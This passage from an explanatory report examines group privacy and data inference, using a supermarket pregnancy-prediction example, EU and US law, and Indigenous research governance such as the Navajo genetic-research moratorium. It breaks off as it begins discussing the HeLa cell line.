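In this case the members' own interests can justify nearly all of the group's claim. A thousand customers' wishes for secrecy might together be enough to stop a supermarket from analysing its sales, even though no single customer's would be. The philosopher Joseph Raz explained jointly held rights this way, though Asgarinia notes that he does not settle how many people are enough or who decides. If the women on the list do not meet his conditions, each still has her own claim against the recruitment agency.

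Members' individual interests explain a group's privacy less well when the group is organised. The Havasupai account of their origins is part of the tribe's identity, and research that contradicts it affects the tribe even if some members do not mind. A right held by the tribe describes this case better than a set of individual complaints.

### The supermarket under each theory

Floridi's retailer is the only one of these theorists' examples that closely resembles the supermarket, so the table applies their general principles.

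| Theory | What the supermarket may not do | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Bloustein | Nothing specific, because the women share no secret | Nobody |
| Floridi | Profile the women without their knowledge or against their wishes, unless special circumstances justify it | The women on the list, once they learn of it |
| Mittelstadt, moderate version | Keep them in the dark about the group it has put them in | The women, or someone acting for them |
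| Mantelero | Run the analysis without an assessment of the harm to the group | The data protection authority |
| Puri | Target them through their membership of the group, even anonymously | The members, and the group as a separate holder of rights |
| Loi and Christen | Make inferences that it could avoid at reasonable cost | Each woman |
| Asgarinia | Give access to the pattern to anyone likely to use it against them | Nobody new, though the analysts acquire a duty |

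The theories differ on when the wrong occurs. For Floridi and Mittelstadt, it occurs when the supermarket puts a woman on the list without her knowledge, so even an offer of free antenatal care would need justifying. For Mantelero and Asgarinia, it depends on the likely harm, so selling the list to the recruitment agency is much worse than sending coupons. This second view fits the case better, since most of the women would object far more strongly to losing job offers than to receiving unwanted post.

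The theories also have to account for the 490 women who are not pregnant. Floridi and Mittelstadt can easily include them, because the supermarket put them in the group. Loi and Christen define inferential privacy in terms of valid inferences, so it is unclear whether a wrong guess reduces it, even though these women also lose job offers.

### Which parts could work as rules

Several of these proposals could become rules without anyone settling whether a cluster holds rights. A regulator could require an assessment before a company looks for sensitive traits, as Mantelero proposes. It could also require the supermarket to show each customer the groups it has put her in, which is Mittelstadt's moderate version. Such notices need care, because a letter telling a woman that she is on a list of probably pregnant customers would also reveal this to anyone at home who opened it.

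Mittelstadt also considers banning some questions, so that a company could not try to infer pregnancy. Such a ban would be easy to state, but it would block the offer of antenatal care along with the recruitment agency's list. A rule against using the inference in hiring would be narrower, and it would protect the 490 as well as the 700. Asgarinia's restrictions on access could support that rule, as long as someone other than the supermarket decided who may see the model's results.

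Applied to a cluster, Floridi's designed group, the inviolate personality of an ad hoc group and the thick right are mainly ways to describe the wrong, here the complaint that the supermarket treated these women as a type and never considered any of them as a person. Such a description is useful where the law protects only identifiable individuals, which is Floridi's criticism of European data protection. But a supermarket cannot negotiate with a list, and these theories don't establish who could accept an apology or agree to a different use of the data.

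A privacy right that belongs to a whole group has a practical effect where the group can already make decisions. For example, a tribal council that holds such a right can refuse a study even if 200 members want to take part, which limits those members' own choices.

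## What protection does the law give to groups?

Neither the European Union nor the United States gives algorithmic groups their own right to privacy, as Floridi or Puri would. Their laws protect individuals, though a few provisions mention groups or let an organisation act for many people. Some of this protection covers people who never supplied any data, but it usually applies only once somebody links an inference to a particular person.

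### Europe protects identifiable people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Information that nobody could reasonably trace to a person is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. The rights to see data, correct them, object to their use and claim compensation belong to the person the data relate to.

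For the registry of 200 carriers, this means that members have rights over their records as long as the registry can identify them. Once the records are truly anonymous, the firm may look for purchases associated with the gene variant without asking anyone, and the pattern it finds relates to nobody in particular. But when the firm runs its model on the customer file, it gives each named customer a score, and each score is personal data. All 100,000 residents then have rights, including the 640 flagged carriers who never joined the registry and the 4,950 people the model flagged by mistake.

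Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate Austrians' political sympathies from social and demographic features. A man who had not consented to this was offended to learn that the algorithm had linked him with a party, and sued for €1,000. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The man had to show that the breach had harmed him, although the harm did not need to be serious.

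The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion and sexual orientation, and the EU's Court of Justice has applied this to data that only suggest such facts. In 2024 it held that a customer's order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even though the medicine may be for someone else. By the same reasoning, a score that marks someone as likely to have diabetes is probably health data too, so a firm would need that person's explicit consent, or one of a few other justifications, to use it.

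### Stopping a practice and paying for it

Few people will sue over a score they have never seen. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf, and lets member states allow such organisations to act without anyone's request. In 2022, in a case that German consumer groups brought against Facebook's owner Meta, the Court of Justice held that the organisation does not have to name individual victims, and that describing a category of identifiable people can be enough. But Article 80 does not let organisations claim compensation without a request, and lawyers dispute whether national law may allow it.

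The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 makes a similar split for consumers. Consumer organisations approved by a member state can ask a court to stop an illegal practice without getting consumers' agreement or proving that anyone lost money. Compensation goes only to consumers who have accepted the organisation as their representative, either by signing up or, in some countries, by not opting out. A judgment may describe the people entitled to payment without naming them, but someone must still identify them.

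If a consumer organisation sued the supermarket that predicted pregnancies, an order to stop would protect every customer, including women who never heard of the case. If the supermarket had kept its list of 1,190 women, it could also find and pay them. But if an advertising company sorts browsers into groups for an hour and then deletes the groups, nobody can prove they were in one. The company would have to stop if it lost in court, but it might never have to pay.

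The directive covers only businesses, so the Dutch parents could not have used it against the tax office.

### "Groups of persons" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions "groups of persons" in many places. The European Parliament's 2023 draft also gave groups a right to complain, but negotiators removed it from the final text.

| | Parliament's draft, 2023 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
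|---|---|---|
| Who counts as affected | A person or a group of persons | No definition |
| Who may complain | People or groups, about a system relating to them | Any person or organisation, about any breach |
| What the authority must do | Report back on progress and outcome | Take the complaint into account |
| If it ignores the complaint | The Act itself gives a right to go to court | Only remedies that exist in other laws |
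| Impact assessments | Duty to involve affected groups' representatives where possible | Suggestion in the preamble |

The surviving right, in Article 85, allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach to complain, according to the official text as it stood in July 2026, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms this. A legal person can be a company or a registered association, so a diabetes charity can complain about a system that has never scored any of its members. An informal group cannot complain as a group, but any of its members can. Commentators often describe the right more narrowly, as one for affected individuals. *Section 4*, an online guide to the Act, lists it among the remedies for "people affected by AI systems".

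So when the negotiators deleted the word "groups", they cost groups little in access. The larger loss was the authority's duty to answer.

The Act also extended the Representative Actions Directive to breaches of the Act, so a consumer organisation can ask a court to stop a banned system. The Act's full title, as given in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lists the directive among the laws it amends.

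Three bans in Article 5 matter here. Nobody may use AI to exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Nobody may use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to infer an individual's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, but health is not on that list. The ban on social scoring comes closest to covering group inference. It applies to systems that rate people or groups over time by their behaviour or by "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. The supermarket's list seems to fall under this ban once a recruitment agency uses it, because shopping has nothing to do with hiring. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give a similar example of a life insurer setting premiums using spending data from a bank.

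Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system before they use it, including which groups it is likely to affect and how it might harm them. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not supermarkets, for example. The assessment would have suited the Dutch tax office, whose officials could have named dual nationals in advance. It is less suited to models that create their own groups, because an organisation cannot easily list those groups beforehand.

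These assessments were due from August 2026. An amending law in force since 27 July has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law's preamble, in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that biased scoring tools can keep "certain groups" from using public services. To help find such bias, the law lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive data. This makes sense because checking whether a model mistreats a minority requires knowing who belongs to it, but it means collecting or inferring more sensitive data about that minority.

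### A ban that covers groups, with a gap

The most direct European protection is in the European Health Data Space Regulation, which will open medical records to researchers, companies and public bodies. New authorities called health data access bodies will issue permits for this access. According to BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025), the regulation applies in stages from 2027, with most of the rules on reusing records beginning in 2029 and those on genetic data in 2031.

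Article 54, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, bans users from making decisions detrimental to a person or a group "based on their electronic health data". The word "their" limits this protection. If an insurer used a pattern in the records of 200 carriers to raise premiums for 640 other people, the clause would not protect the 640, because the decision would be based on other people's health data.

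The next clause may protect people whose records are not in the dataset. It bans worse insurance terms, loan conditions and job decisions that discriminate against a person or group "on the basis of the health data obtained". The clause omits "their" before "health data", and an insurer that uses the pattern it learned from those records is acting on the data it obtained. This reading seems better, because a ban on harming groups would achieve little if it covered only groups whose every member was in the dataset. No authority has had to decide the question, because the ban does not yet apply.

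Either way, it binds only those who get data through a permit. Researchers can publish a pattern they found lawfully, and an insurer needs no permit to read about it, so the insurer isn't bound.

The regulation gives groups two useful procedures. Access bodies must publish each application soon after it arrives and normally have three months to decide, so a patients' association can find out about a study before it starts. People and organisations can also complain "individually or, where relevant, collectively" if their rights or interests are harmed, and the access body must tell them its decision. For health data, this is close to what Parliament wanted for AI in general.

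The right to refuse remains individual. Anyone may opt out of reuse without giving a reason, but this removes only their own records. Member states may also let public authorities use the records of people who have opted out, if the authorities need those records for important public purposes and cannot get them in time by other means.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that data would not always count as personal even if someone could use them to identify a person. Firms holding records without names would have had a stronger case that the GDPR did not apply to them. The member states rejected this change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook*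 (2026). They kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The same position would make AI training easier. According to *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, a new Article 88bis would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI", so they would not need consent. noyb calls this "digital expropriation". The text keeps a right to object in specific cases, and health data would still need a separate justification. However, White reports that the member states also want to allow sensitive data in AI training under safeguards. For a group, the right to object has the same weakness as any other individual refusal.

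Another proposal would add a definition of "scientific research" to the GDPR. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, observes that no EU law defines research in its operative provisions. The definition matters to groups because the GDPR makes it easier to reuse data for research than for most other purposes.

None of this is law. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only when Parliament has its own position, which it did not have in late October. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analysed more than 1,000 amendments proposed in Parliament to the privacy provisions.

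### What American review boards may weigh

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Federally funded research on people follows a regulation called the Common Rule, under which ethics boards review studies. Section 46.111(a)(2) requires that risks to participants be reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the same section, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility.

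Suppose a university proposes to study why diabetes is common in one neighbourhood. The ethics board may count the value of the findings to everyone, but it is not supposed to count the risk that insurers might use them against the neighbourhood. *Our Theater of Anonymity* (Meeder and Doerr, 2025) points out that boards weigh benefits to society against risks to participants alone.

The rule sensibly prevents a board from blocking a study of police violence or vaccine safety because its members fear the political consequences. Hospital ethics boards also have no particular skill at predicting how insurers or legislators will behave. But the rule's wording keeps boards from considering even harms that are easy to foresee, such as the stigma of a paper on schizophrenia in a named tribe. A board could arguably count the stigma to participants, who belong to the tribe, but it could not count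 the stigma to the Havasupai who gave no blood.

Many studies never reach this stage. The Common Rule defines a human subject partly by whether the researcher has identifiable private information, so a study of existing records without identifying details involves no human subjects and doesn't need consent or a board's approval. Studies of identifiable medical records can also qualify for an exemption that requires no consent. Meeder and Doerr explain that this exemption used to cover only existing records, but the revised rule extended it to records clinics will collect in future.

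Federal officials proposed in 2015 to require consent for research on blood and tissue samples, even those without names attached. They dropped the idea after researchers objected, partly because it would have made existing collections unusable. The proposal would have done little about models trained on records, because the officials stressed that it did not apply to data.

Meeder and Doerr would replace the focus on identifiability with engagement between researchers and the communities they study. This would not always mean less research, because some people with rare diseases want wider sharing than the current standard allows and accept the risk to their privacy. The Common Rule does not require such engagement, though other laws, such as a tribe's own, may. The Common Rule also does not bind a company that pays for its own research, as most of the firms in these examples do.

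### States that regulate the inference

Some state laws now cover inferences directly. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, protects health information that a company derives from other data "by any means, including algorithms or machine learning". A company needs a customer's consent to infer that she is pregnant, unless it needs the inference to provide something she asked for, and it needs her signed authorisation to sell that inference. She can sue over a violation only if she has lost money or property.

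Colorado's privacy rules require companies to get consent before making "sensitive data inferences", which include conclusions about health, race, religion and sexual orientation. There is a narrow exception for inferences whose purpose is obvious and which the company deletes within 24 hours. Only public officials can enforce the consent requirement. In California, inferences that a company uses to build a profile count as personal information, so a consumer can ask to see them, though she cannot sue if the company refuses.

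These laws do more for carriers who never joined a registry than the Common Rule does. But all three protect only consumers the company can identify, and none gives anyone a say over the pattern.

### Does inference break privacy law?

The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* that privacy law cannot easily handle inferences because they defeat two of its foundations, one of which is notice and consent. Target's customers knew they were buying lotion and cotton balls, but not that these purchases revealed a pregnancy. Nobody can describe in advance everything that AI will be able to infer, so Solove calls the idea that people control what they share "a complete farce".

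The other foundation is the special category for sensitive data. If a law ignores inferences, a company can get around it by inferring an illness from grocery purchases. But if the law covers all data from which an illness can be inferred, grocery purchases become health data, and so does nearly everything else. Solove concludes that privacy laws face a dilemma.

Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He reports that researchers inferred drug use from Facebook likes with 65% accuracy and race with 95%. These figures match those in a 2013 study that reported AUC, the measure used in the chest X-ray study, rather than accuracy. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so the result for drug use is poor.

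Washington's law suggests a reply to the second argument. Under that law, a shop's record of cotton ball purchases is ordinary data until the shop uses it to work out who is pregnant, so lawmakers do not have to decide which products are sensitive. Engelmann and Nissenbaum, who answered an earlier version of Solove's view, also want to keep the sensitive categories. One weakness of regulating inferences is that a shop can train a model to predict who will buy a cot without ever mentioning pregnancy.

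The same approach partly answers the argument about consent. A shop that wants to identify pregnant customers can ask them first. But Solove is right that it cannot ask about an inference it does not expect to make. Asking also does not protect the group, because a customer who refuses only keeps herself off the list.

### One diabetes model under both systems

Suppose a firm obtains a hospital's diabetes records, without patients' names, and trains a model to recognise diabetics by their shopping. It then uses a named customer file to score every adult in one town and sells the scores to a life insurer, which charges people with high scores more.

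| Who | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A patient whose record trained the model | Can complain or sue if the records were not truly anonymous | Usually has no claim if the hospital removed identifying details properly |
| A flagged diabetic who supplied no record | Can complain to the data protection authority, and can sue for proven harm | Can sue the firm in Washington if she lost money; can complain to officials in Colorado or California; elsewhere often has no claim |
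| A resident flagged by mistake | The same, and can demand a correction | Much the same, though the state laws are less clear about wrong guesses |
| A diabetes association | Can complain under the AI Act; can seek a court order if the state has approved it | Can sometimes sue for its members, mainly to stop the practice |
| The town's diabetics as a group | No claim of their own | No claim of their own |

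The insurer's use of shopping data may also fall under the AI Act's ban on social scoring. Once the Act's postponed rules apply, the insurer would have to assess the harm to groups and explain its decisions to the people affected. If the hospital records came through a permit under the Health Data Space Regulation, Article 54 of that regulation would also apply.

American residents have weaker rights than Europeans, but can more easily enforce them together. In a class action, one flagged resident can sue for everyone in her position, and the others share in any damages unless they opt out. The firm's own list shows who they are. In much of Europe, each resident would have to sign up, so anyone who hadn't heard of the case would be left out.

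If an employer bought the scores, American disability law would help the people flagged by mistake, because it covers anyone an employer wrongly regards as disabled.

The insurer could avoid most of these claims by dropping the individual scores and raising prices for the whole postcode based on the postcode's high average score. Every resident would then pay more, whether or not they had diabetes. In Europe the GDPR would still cover the address on each quote, but an average for the postcode is not clearly health data about any one resident. Americans could complain to their state's insurance regulator.

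European discrimination law has dealt with a similar case about ethnicity. A Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district because it assumed people there tampered with them. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and in 2015 the Court of Justice held that the law protected her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. But that law covers only race and ethnic origin. The EU's ban on disability discrimination applies only to work, so a resident of the diabetic postcode would have to rely on her own country's law.

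## Who has the standing to consent for a group?

If the town's diabetics had a legal claim as a group, somebody would have to exercise it for them. The whole town elected the mayor, but most residents don't have diabetes. A diabetes association knows the subject, though many of the town's diabetics may never have joined. A local doctor treats hundreds of them, but none of them asked her to speak for the rest. The mayor, the association and the doctor could all give useful advice, but whether any of them could consent for the group depends on their standing, meaning whatever makes their decision count as the group's.

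### Asking, refusing and agreeing

"Community consent" is a loose term that can mean anything from a public meeting to a binding decision. Suppose a university wants to train a model on the records of 300 of a town's 10,000 diabetics and publish the model. If the group has only a right to be consulted, the university must listen to its representatives but may go ahead over their objections. If the group has a veto, its representatives can stop the study. If the group can consent in the strict sense, its representatives' agreement also counts as each member's own, so a diabetic whom the model later identifies can't complain that they never agreed.

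Most bodies that approve research claim only the power to veto it and let individuals decide whether to take part. For example, the Navajo Nation's review board requires each participant's consent as well as its own approval, according to Diné College's *Voices of the Diné Summit Spotlights Genetic Research and Indigenous Health* (2025). This works well in a drug trial, where anyone who disagrees with the board can decline the drug, but badly for group inferences. A diabetic who keeps her record out of the university's model is still one of the 9,700 people it applies to. By approving the research, the representatives expose her whether or not she agrees, so they have consented for her even if they only meant not to veto it.

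Refusal can harm people too, by delaying a treatment. But someone who disagrees with a refusal can sometimes join a study elsewhere, while no member of the group can opt out of what a model infers about the group. This is a reason to require more standing to consent than to refuse. The reason is weaker for a disease that is common only in that group, since there may be no study elsewhere to join.

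### What confers standing

Democratic theory usually starts with authorisation and accountability. *Self-Authorized Representatives* (Montanaro, 2008) gives the example of senators, whom voters choose and can later vote out. Three other features might help give a representative standing to consent. She may resemble the people she speaks for, for instance by having the same illness. Her remit may be limited, for instance to a single study. And members who disagree with her may be able to opt out.

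Weijer and Emanuel (2000), in *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research*, tried to match protections to communities. They identified the characteristics of communities that matter for research, used these to sort communities into types, and listed the protections that researchers could offer. They then worked out which characteristics each protection depends on, and so which protections suit each type. Consent depends on a legitimate political authority that can give it. Consultation needs only somebody who can represent the community. Applied to the groups in earlier sections, the scheme gives these results:

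| Group | Political authority | Representatives | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Havasupai | Yes | Yes | Consent and consultation |
| People with a disease who have an association | No | Yes | Consultation |
| Women on the supermarket's list | No | No | Nothing beyond the usual rules |

The scheme sensibly avoids protections that nobody could use. But it protects groups according to their capacity to use the protection, and the women on the supermarket's list may need it as much as anyone. It also needs to consider what each authority is entitled to decide. The town's mayor has legitimate political authority over a territory, but that doesn't include deciding what insurers may learn about diabetics.

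*Speaking for Others* (Salkin, 2024) instead discusses informal representatives, whom nobody elected, from Martin Luther King to the neighbour who is free on the evening of the council meeting. Someone becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as one. If the councillors take the neighbour's complaint as the street's complaint, he represents the street, even if he only meant to speak for himself. Similarly, a research team that asks one patient what diabetics think gives her a power to represent other diabetics that they never gave her.

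Salkin values these representatives because they voice interests that elected politicians ignore and can make people aware that they belong to a group at all. But she thinks a representative can make concessions on a group's behalf only if the group has authorised her. Booker T. Washington's 1895 speech to an audience of Black and white southerners shows the danger of unauthorised concessions. He said that the wisest Black Americans thought it folly to agitate for social equality, and he pledged their patient help, though no Black voters had chosen him to offer that. Agreeing to a harmful group inference is also a concession, so on this view an unelected patient advocate may inform, advise and object, but she can't consent for the group.

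Her account also places duties on both representatives and their audiences. Representatives of marginalised groups must consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. An audience may treat someone as a spokesperson only if it reasonably believes that the person knows enough, is willing, and has or would have the group's authorisation. A hospital committee with one seat for "the patient voice" would struggle to meet the last condition unless someone had asked the other patients whether that person could speak for them.

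Resembling the group matters less for a representative than it first appears. People with a condition often understand it better, and others with the condition may trust them more. But a carrier of a stigmatised gene variant who represents other carriers on a committee reveals that she is one. Salkin considers this risk a reason to accept an outsider instead.

She also describes groups that exist only because outsiders have lumped people together, such as people who "look Muslim". The 490 women whom the supermarket wrongly took to be pregnant are a group like this. Their representative should tell the supermarket that it has made a mistake, but a representative of the 700 women on the same list who really were pregnant would want it to keep quiet or stop looking. One person could hardly represent both groups.

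On all these views, consent requires authorisation but consultation does not. The usual democratic account also requires accountability, whereas Salkin accepts that informal representatives mostly lack it and offers their duties as a partial substitute. None of the views requires representatives to resemble the people they represent. A limited remit seems merely good practice for most representatives, but it becomes important when one decision can expose thousands of people for years. A way out for dissenters is the hardest condition to meet, because the inference will still apply to members who leave the organisation.

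### Are groups bad gatekeepers?

Juengst (1998), in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, argued that researchers should not seek a group's permission for studies of human genetic variation. Geneticists in these studies are studying demes, populations whose members mostly have children with one another. A deme's boundaries are unknown until the research is done, so researchers cannot ask its permission first. Demes also lack moral standing, much as a model's clusters do on Asgarinia's view. Researchers could instead ask a recognised social group, such as a tribe, to stand in for the deme, but the two would only partly match. The social group would then bear the risks of the findings, and its approval could not protect it from them. Juengst concluded that individuals may have to protect the groups they care about, and that scientists may have to warn them that they need to.

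Fieldwork in the southern Philippines also illustrates how hard group boundaries can be to draw. Population geneticists usually recruit people who say that all four grandparents belonged to one ethnic group or lived in one area, and then sort them into separate populations. *Ethical challenges in genetic research among Philippine Indigenous Peoples* reports that this method suited the Sulu Archipelago badly, because people there have long moved and married between islands and the names of ethnic groups are complicated.

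But this objection is much weaker against a group that defines its own membership. A tribe decides who its citizens are, and it can control the use of their data and of its name even if its membership doesn't match any deme. *Working with All of Us data*, the handbook of the All of Us Research Program, a large American health study, warns researchers who use data from American Indian and Alaska Native participants that genetic markers do not show that someone is enrolled in a tribe.

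The claim that approval gives no protection is partly right. If a tribe approves a study of schizophrenia and the study finds a high rate, the tribe's approval does not change that result. But approval usually comes with terms about which questions researchers may ask and who owns the samples. A group can also keep some control until the results are ready. *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia* reports that Taiwanese law requires collective consent both for research on the island's Indigenous peoples and for publishing the results, though officials were still debating how to put the rule into practice when the article appeared. A right to block publication answers Juengst better than a right to block the study, because the group can decide after seeing the results. But it also lets the group suppress findings that are true and useful.

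Around the same time as Juengst, the bioethicists Morris Foster and Richard Sharp replied more modestly that reviewing a study with a community can uncover risks that outsiders miss, even if the community cannot approve or reject it. Juengst's own alternative also does little for anyone facing a group inference. Individuals who care about their group can withhold their own data, but the earlier example of the 200 carriers shows how few people have to consent for the inference to be made.

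Gatekeepers may also serve themselves. Leaders could approve a harmful study for money or block one that might embarrass them, such as a study of pollution from a mine that pays their government. Requiring individual consent partly checks the first abuse, because leaders who approve a study still cannot enrol anyone without that person's agreement, but it does not stop leaders from blocking a study.

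### The Navajo moratorium

The Navajo Nation has an elected council and a research review board dating from 1996, so it has about as good a claim to decide for its members as any group can. In April 2002, a year before the Havasupai learned how their blood samples had been used, a committee of the council approved a moratorium on genetic research "within the jurisdiction of the Navajo Nation" until the council amended its research code. According to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, the committee first consulted tribal leaders, traditional healers and Navajo people with medical or scientific training. They were worried that the Nation had no policy for preventing harm from such research.

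The moratorium was a stopgap that has now lasted 24 years, presumably longer than the committee expected. By 2017 leaders, researchers and even medicine men were close to a consensus that the Nation should allow genetic research, according to Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research*, a report from a policy workshop. The Nation approved a working group in 2018, and KNAU (2021), an Arizona public radio station, reported that the group had a draft policy. Participants at a summit in May 2025 were still discussing what the policy should be. Navajo Nation Council's *Approved Agenda Regular Meeting* (2026) shows that the working group was still meeting a year later, chaired by a council delegate and with a traditional healer among its members.

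Navajo citizens have been less sure than the people at the workshop. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* surveyed 690 of them in the winter of 2018–19:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did you know about the moratorium? | 25% yes, 63% no, 12% unsure |
| Should the Nation lift it? | 36% yes, 18% no, 46% unsure |
| Should the Nation allow genetic research on health and disease? | 79% chose it |
| Should the Nation allow genetic research on migration? | 46% chose it |
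| Should a future policy include tribal oversight? | About 80% called it important |
| Should the researchers be Navajo? | 71% called it important |

The researchers mostly recruited people at public meetings, some of which covered genetics, so awareness across the Nation may well be lower. The sample also had a much higher share of women, and a higher share of residents of the Nation, than the Navajo population as a whole.

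The moratorium can be legitimate even though 63% of respondents had never heard of it, because the council's authority comes from elections and few citizens of any country could list its laws. But voters cannot reward or punish delegates for a policy they don't know about, which weakens accountability. People who knew about the moratorium were more likely to want it lifted, and more willing to give samples if community leaders had reviewed the research. They also tended to have more education, so it is hard to say whether learning about the moratorium would change other people's minds. Nearly half the respondents were unsure, and many written comments asked for more information before anyone decided.

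The answers about health and migration are a good argument for a policy rather than a ban. The moratorium stops both kinds of research, although four-fifths of respondents would have allowed one of them. A review board can approve a diabetes study and reject a study of tribal origins, which differential privacy cannot do. One respondent wanted to know whether her autoimmune diseases were hereditary or came from uranium, which companies mined on Navajo land for decades, but there has been no genetic study on the Nation to help her find out.

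### What a tribe can control

The Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research applies only within its jurisdiction, where about 47% of Navajo people lived at the 2010 census. Navajo people who live elsewhere, such as in Phoenix, can join any genetic study that accepts them, so those who disagree with the ban can still take part and researchers can still recruit Navajo participants.

The National Institutes of Health's All of Us programme has tried to respect tribal governments without giving them a veto. It doesn't recruit on tribal land, and says it would do so only with the approval of the tribe concerned. As of its current guidance, it has no partnerships with tribes to recruit there. But eligible people who live on tribal land can still enrol online or at a centre elsewhere. The programme says it doesn't ask every tribe first partly because it lacks the resources to track each participant's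 tribe, and because some of the 574 federally recognised tribes have no ethics board.

| Source of data | What a tribe can do |
|---|---|
| A study on tribal land | Refuse it, or set terms |
| A citizen who joins All of Us | Withhold approval for researchers to see which tribe she named |
| A commercial genetic test | Very little once the citizen has taken it |
| A city hospital's stored samples | Very little, though many people think the tribe should have a say |
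| A model trained on other people | Nothing |

In slides published by the US National Human Genome Research Institute, Tsosie (2023) describes a dilemma that genetic tests pose for Indigenous patients. If they avoid testing because they fear how companies will use their data, they lose any benefit. If they take a test, they may learn little, because the databases used to interpret results include too few Indigenous people. Their data may also end up in a public database, and a hospital that treats them for cancer may store samples for research without any tribe's approval.

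Tribes hold that their interest extends beyond the reservation. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* describes a three-day meeting of 36 specialists, where solidarity emerged as a main reason for tribal nations to review research on Native people wherever they live. The workshop started from the fact that it is unclear who should approve such research. More than two-thirds of the 4.1 million Americans who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live in urban areas, so this uncertainty affects most of them.

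A genetic study done off a reservation can still expose information about people living on it. Suppose a study in Phoenix finds that a Navajo woman has a rare, harmful gene variant that she inherited from one of her parents. Her brother on the reservation now has a 50% chance of carrying it, his children 25% and her first cousins about 12.5%. Before the study, the best estimate for each of them might have been well under 1%. The Nation refused genetic research on its land, but it cannot undo these inferences.

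An inference from people who live elsewhere may also be wrong. When All of Us compared its Native participants with data that tribes on tribal land had volunteered, it found substantial differences in income, access to health care and cultural practices. It therefore tells researchers not to generalise from its participants to all Native Americans. If someone does so anyway, a tribe that has kept its data private must either leave the error uncorrected or release data to correct it.

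One of the programme's rules is unusual because it forbids the inference itself. Researchers may not use a participant's location to infer whether she is Native or which tribe she belongs to. They also may not treat use of the Indian Health Service, the federal health provider for Native Americans, as a sign of tribal membership. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose access, and the programme may publish their name. But the rule binds only people who have signed up to use the data.

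### Codes and principles

Some Indigenous peoples have no single government to set such rules. The San, for example, live in several southern African countries, mostly Botswana and Namibia. In 2010 an international team published genetic data from four San men in Namibia. The men had given recorded consent, and several ethics boards had approved the project, but San leaders objected that nobody had asked them and that parts of the paper were private and insulting. In 2017 San leaders in South Africa issued the San Code of Research Ethics. In it, they ask researchers to respect the community as well as individuals, to act with honesty, justice, fairness and care, and to submit their proposals to the San Council for approval.

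The code has no legal force, so it depends on universities, funders and journals refusing to support researchers who ignore it. The South African council that wrote it represents San communities in that country, but the four men in the 2010 study lived in Namibia. A geneticist with the council's approval could still learn a good deal about San people in other countries who had no part in choosing the council.

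The CARE principles apply more widely. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous scholars and advocates, published them in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement an earlier set for making research data easy to find and reuse, which does not address who should decide on reuse.

Applied to AI, "authority to control" would require a developer to ask before training on a people's data and to have some way to honour a later refusal. However, deleting a dataset does not remove what a model has learned from it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has kept control of its data. In 2018 it collected hundreds of hours of spoken Māori from volunteers, built its own speech recognition system and declined to hand the recordings to outside companies. It lets others use its work only on terms meant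 to benefit Māori. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model that had learned some Māori from audio on the internet. Te Hiku still controlled its recordings, but it could not stop a company from building a model of the language without them.

Publication is one of the last points at which anyone can intervene before a finding becomes public and available to companies that train language models on scientific papers. In September 2026, a team of Indigenous scholars led by Lydia Jennings issued guidelines for researchers, publishers and institutions on using and representing Indigenous data, as Native News Online reported in *Indigenous Scholars Establish Guidelines for Governance of Indigenous Data in Scholarly Publishing* (2026). Journals can follow the guidelines even if the research took place far from tribal land, which makes them a useful addition to review boards, provided that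 journals know whom to ask when a paper concerns people from many tribes.

### The Lacks family and the HeLa genome

A family has no government, but its members share genes, so they have an unusually direct interest in one another's data. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without asking her. She died that year, but her cells kept dividing in the laboratory, and scientists around the world still use them under the name HeLa.

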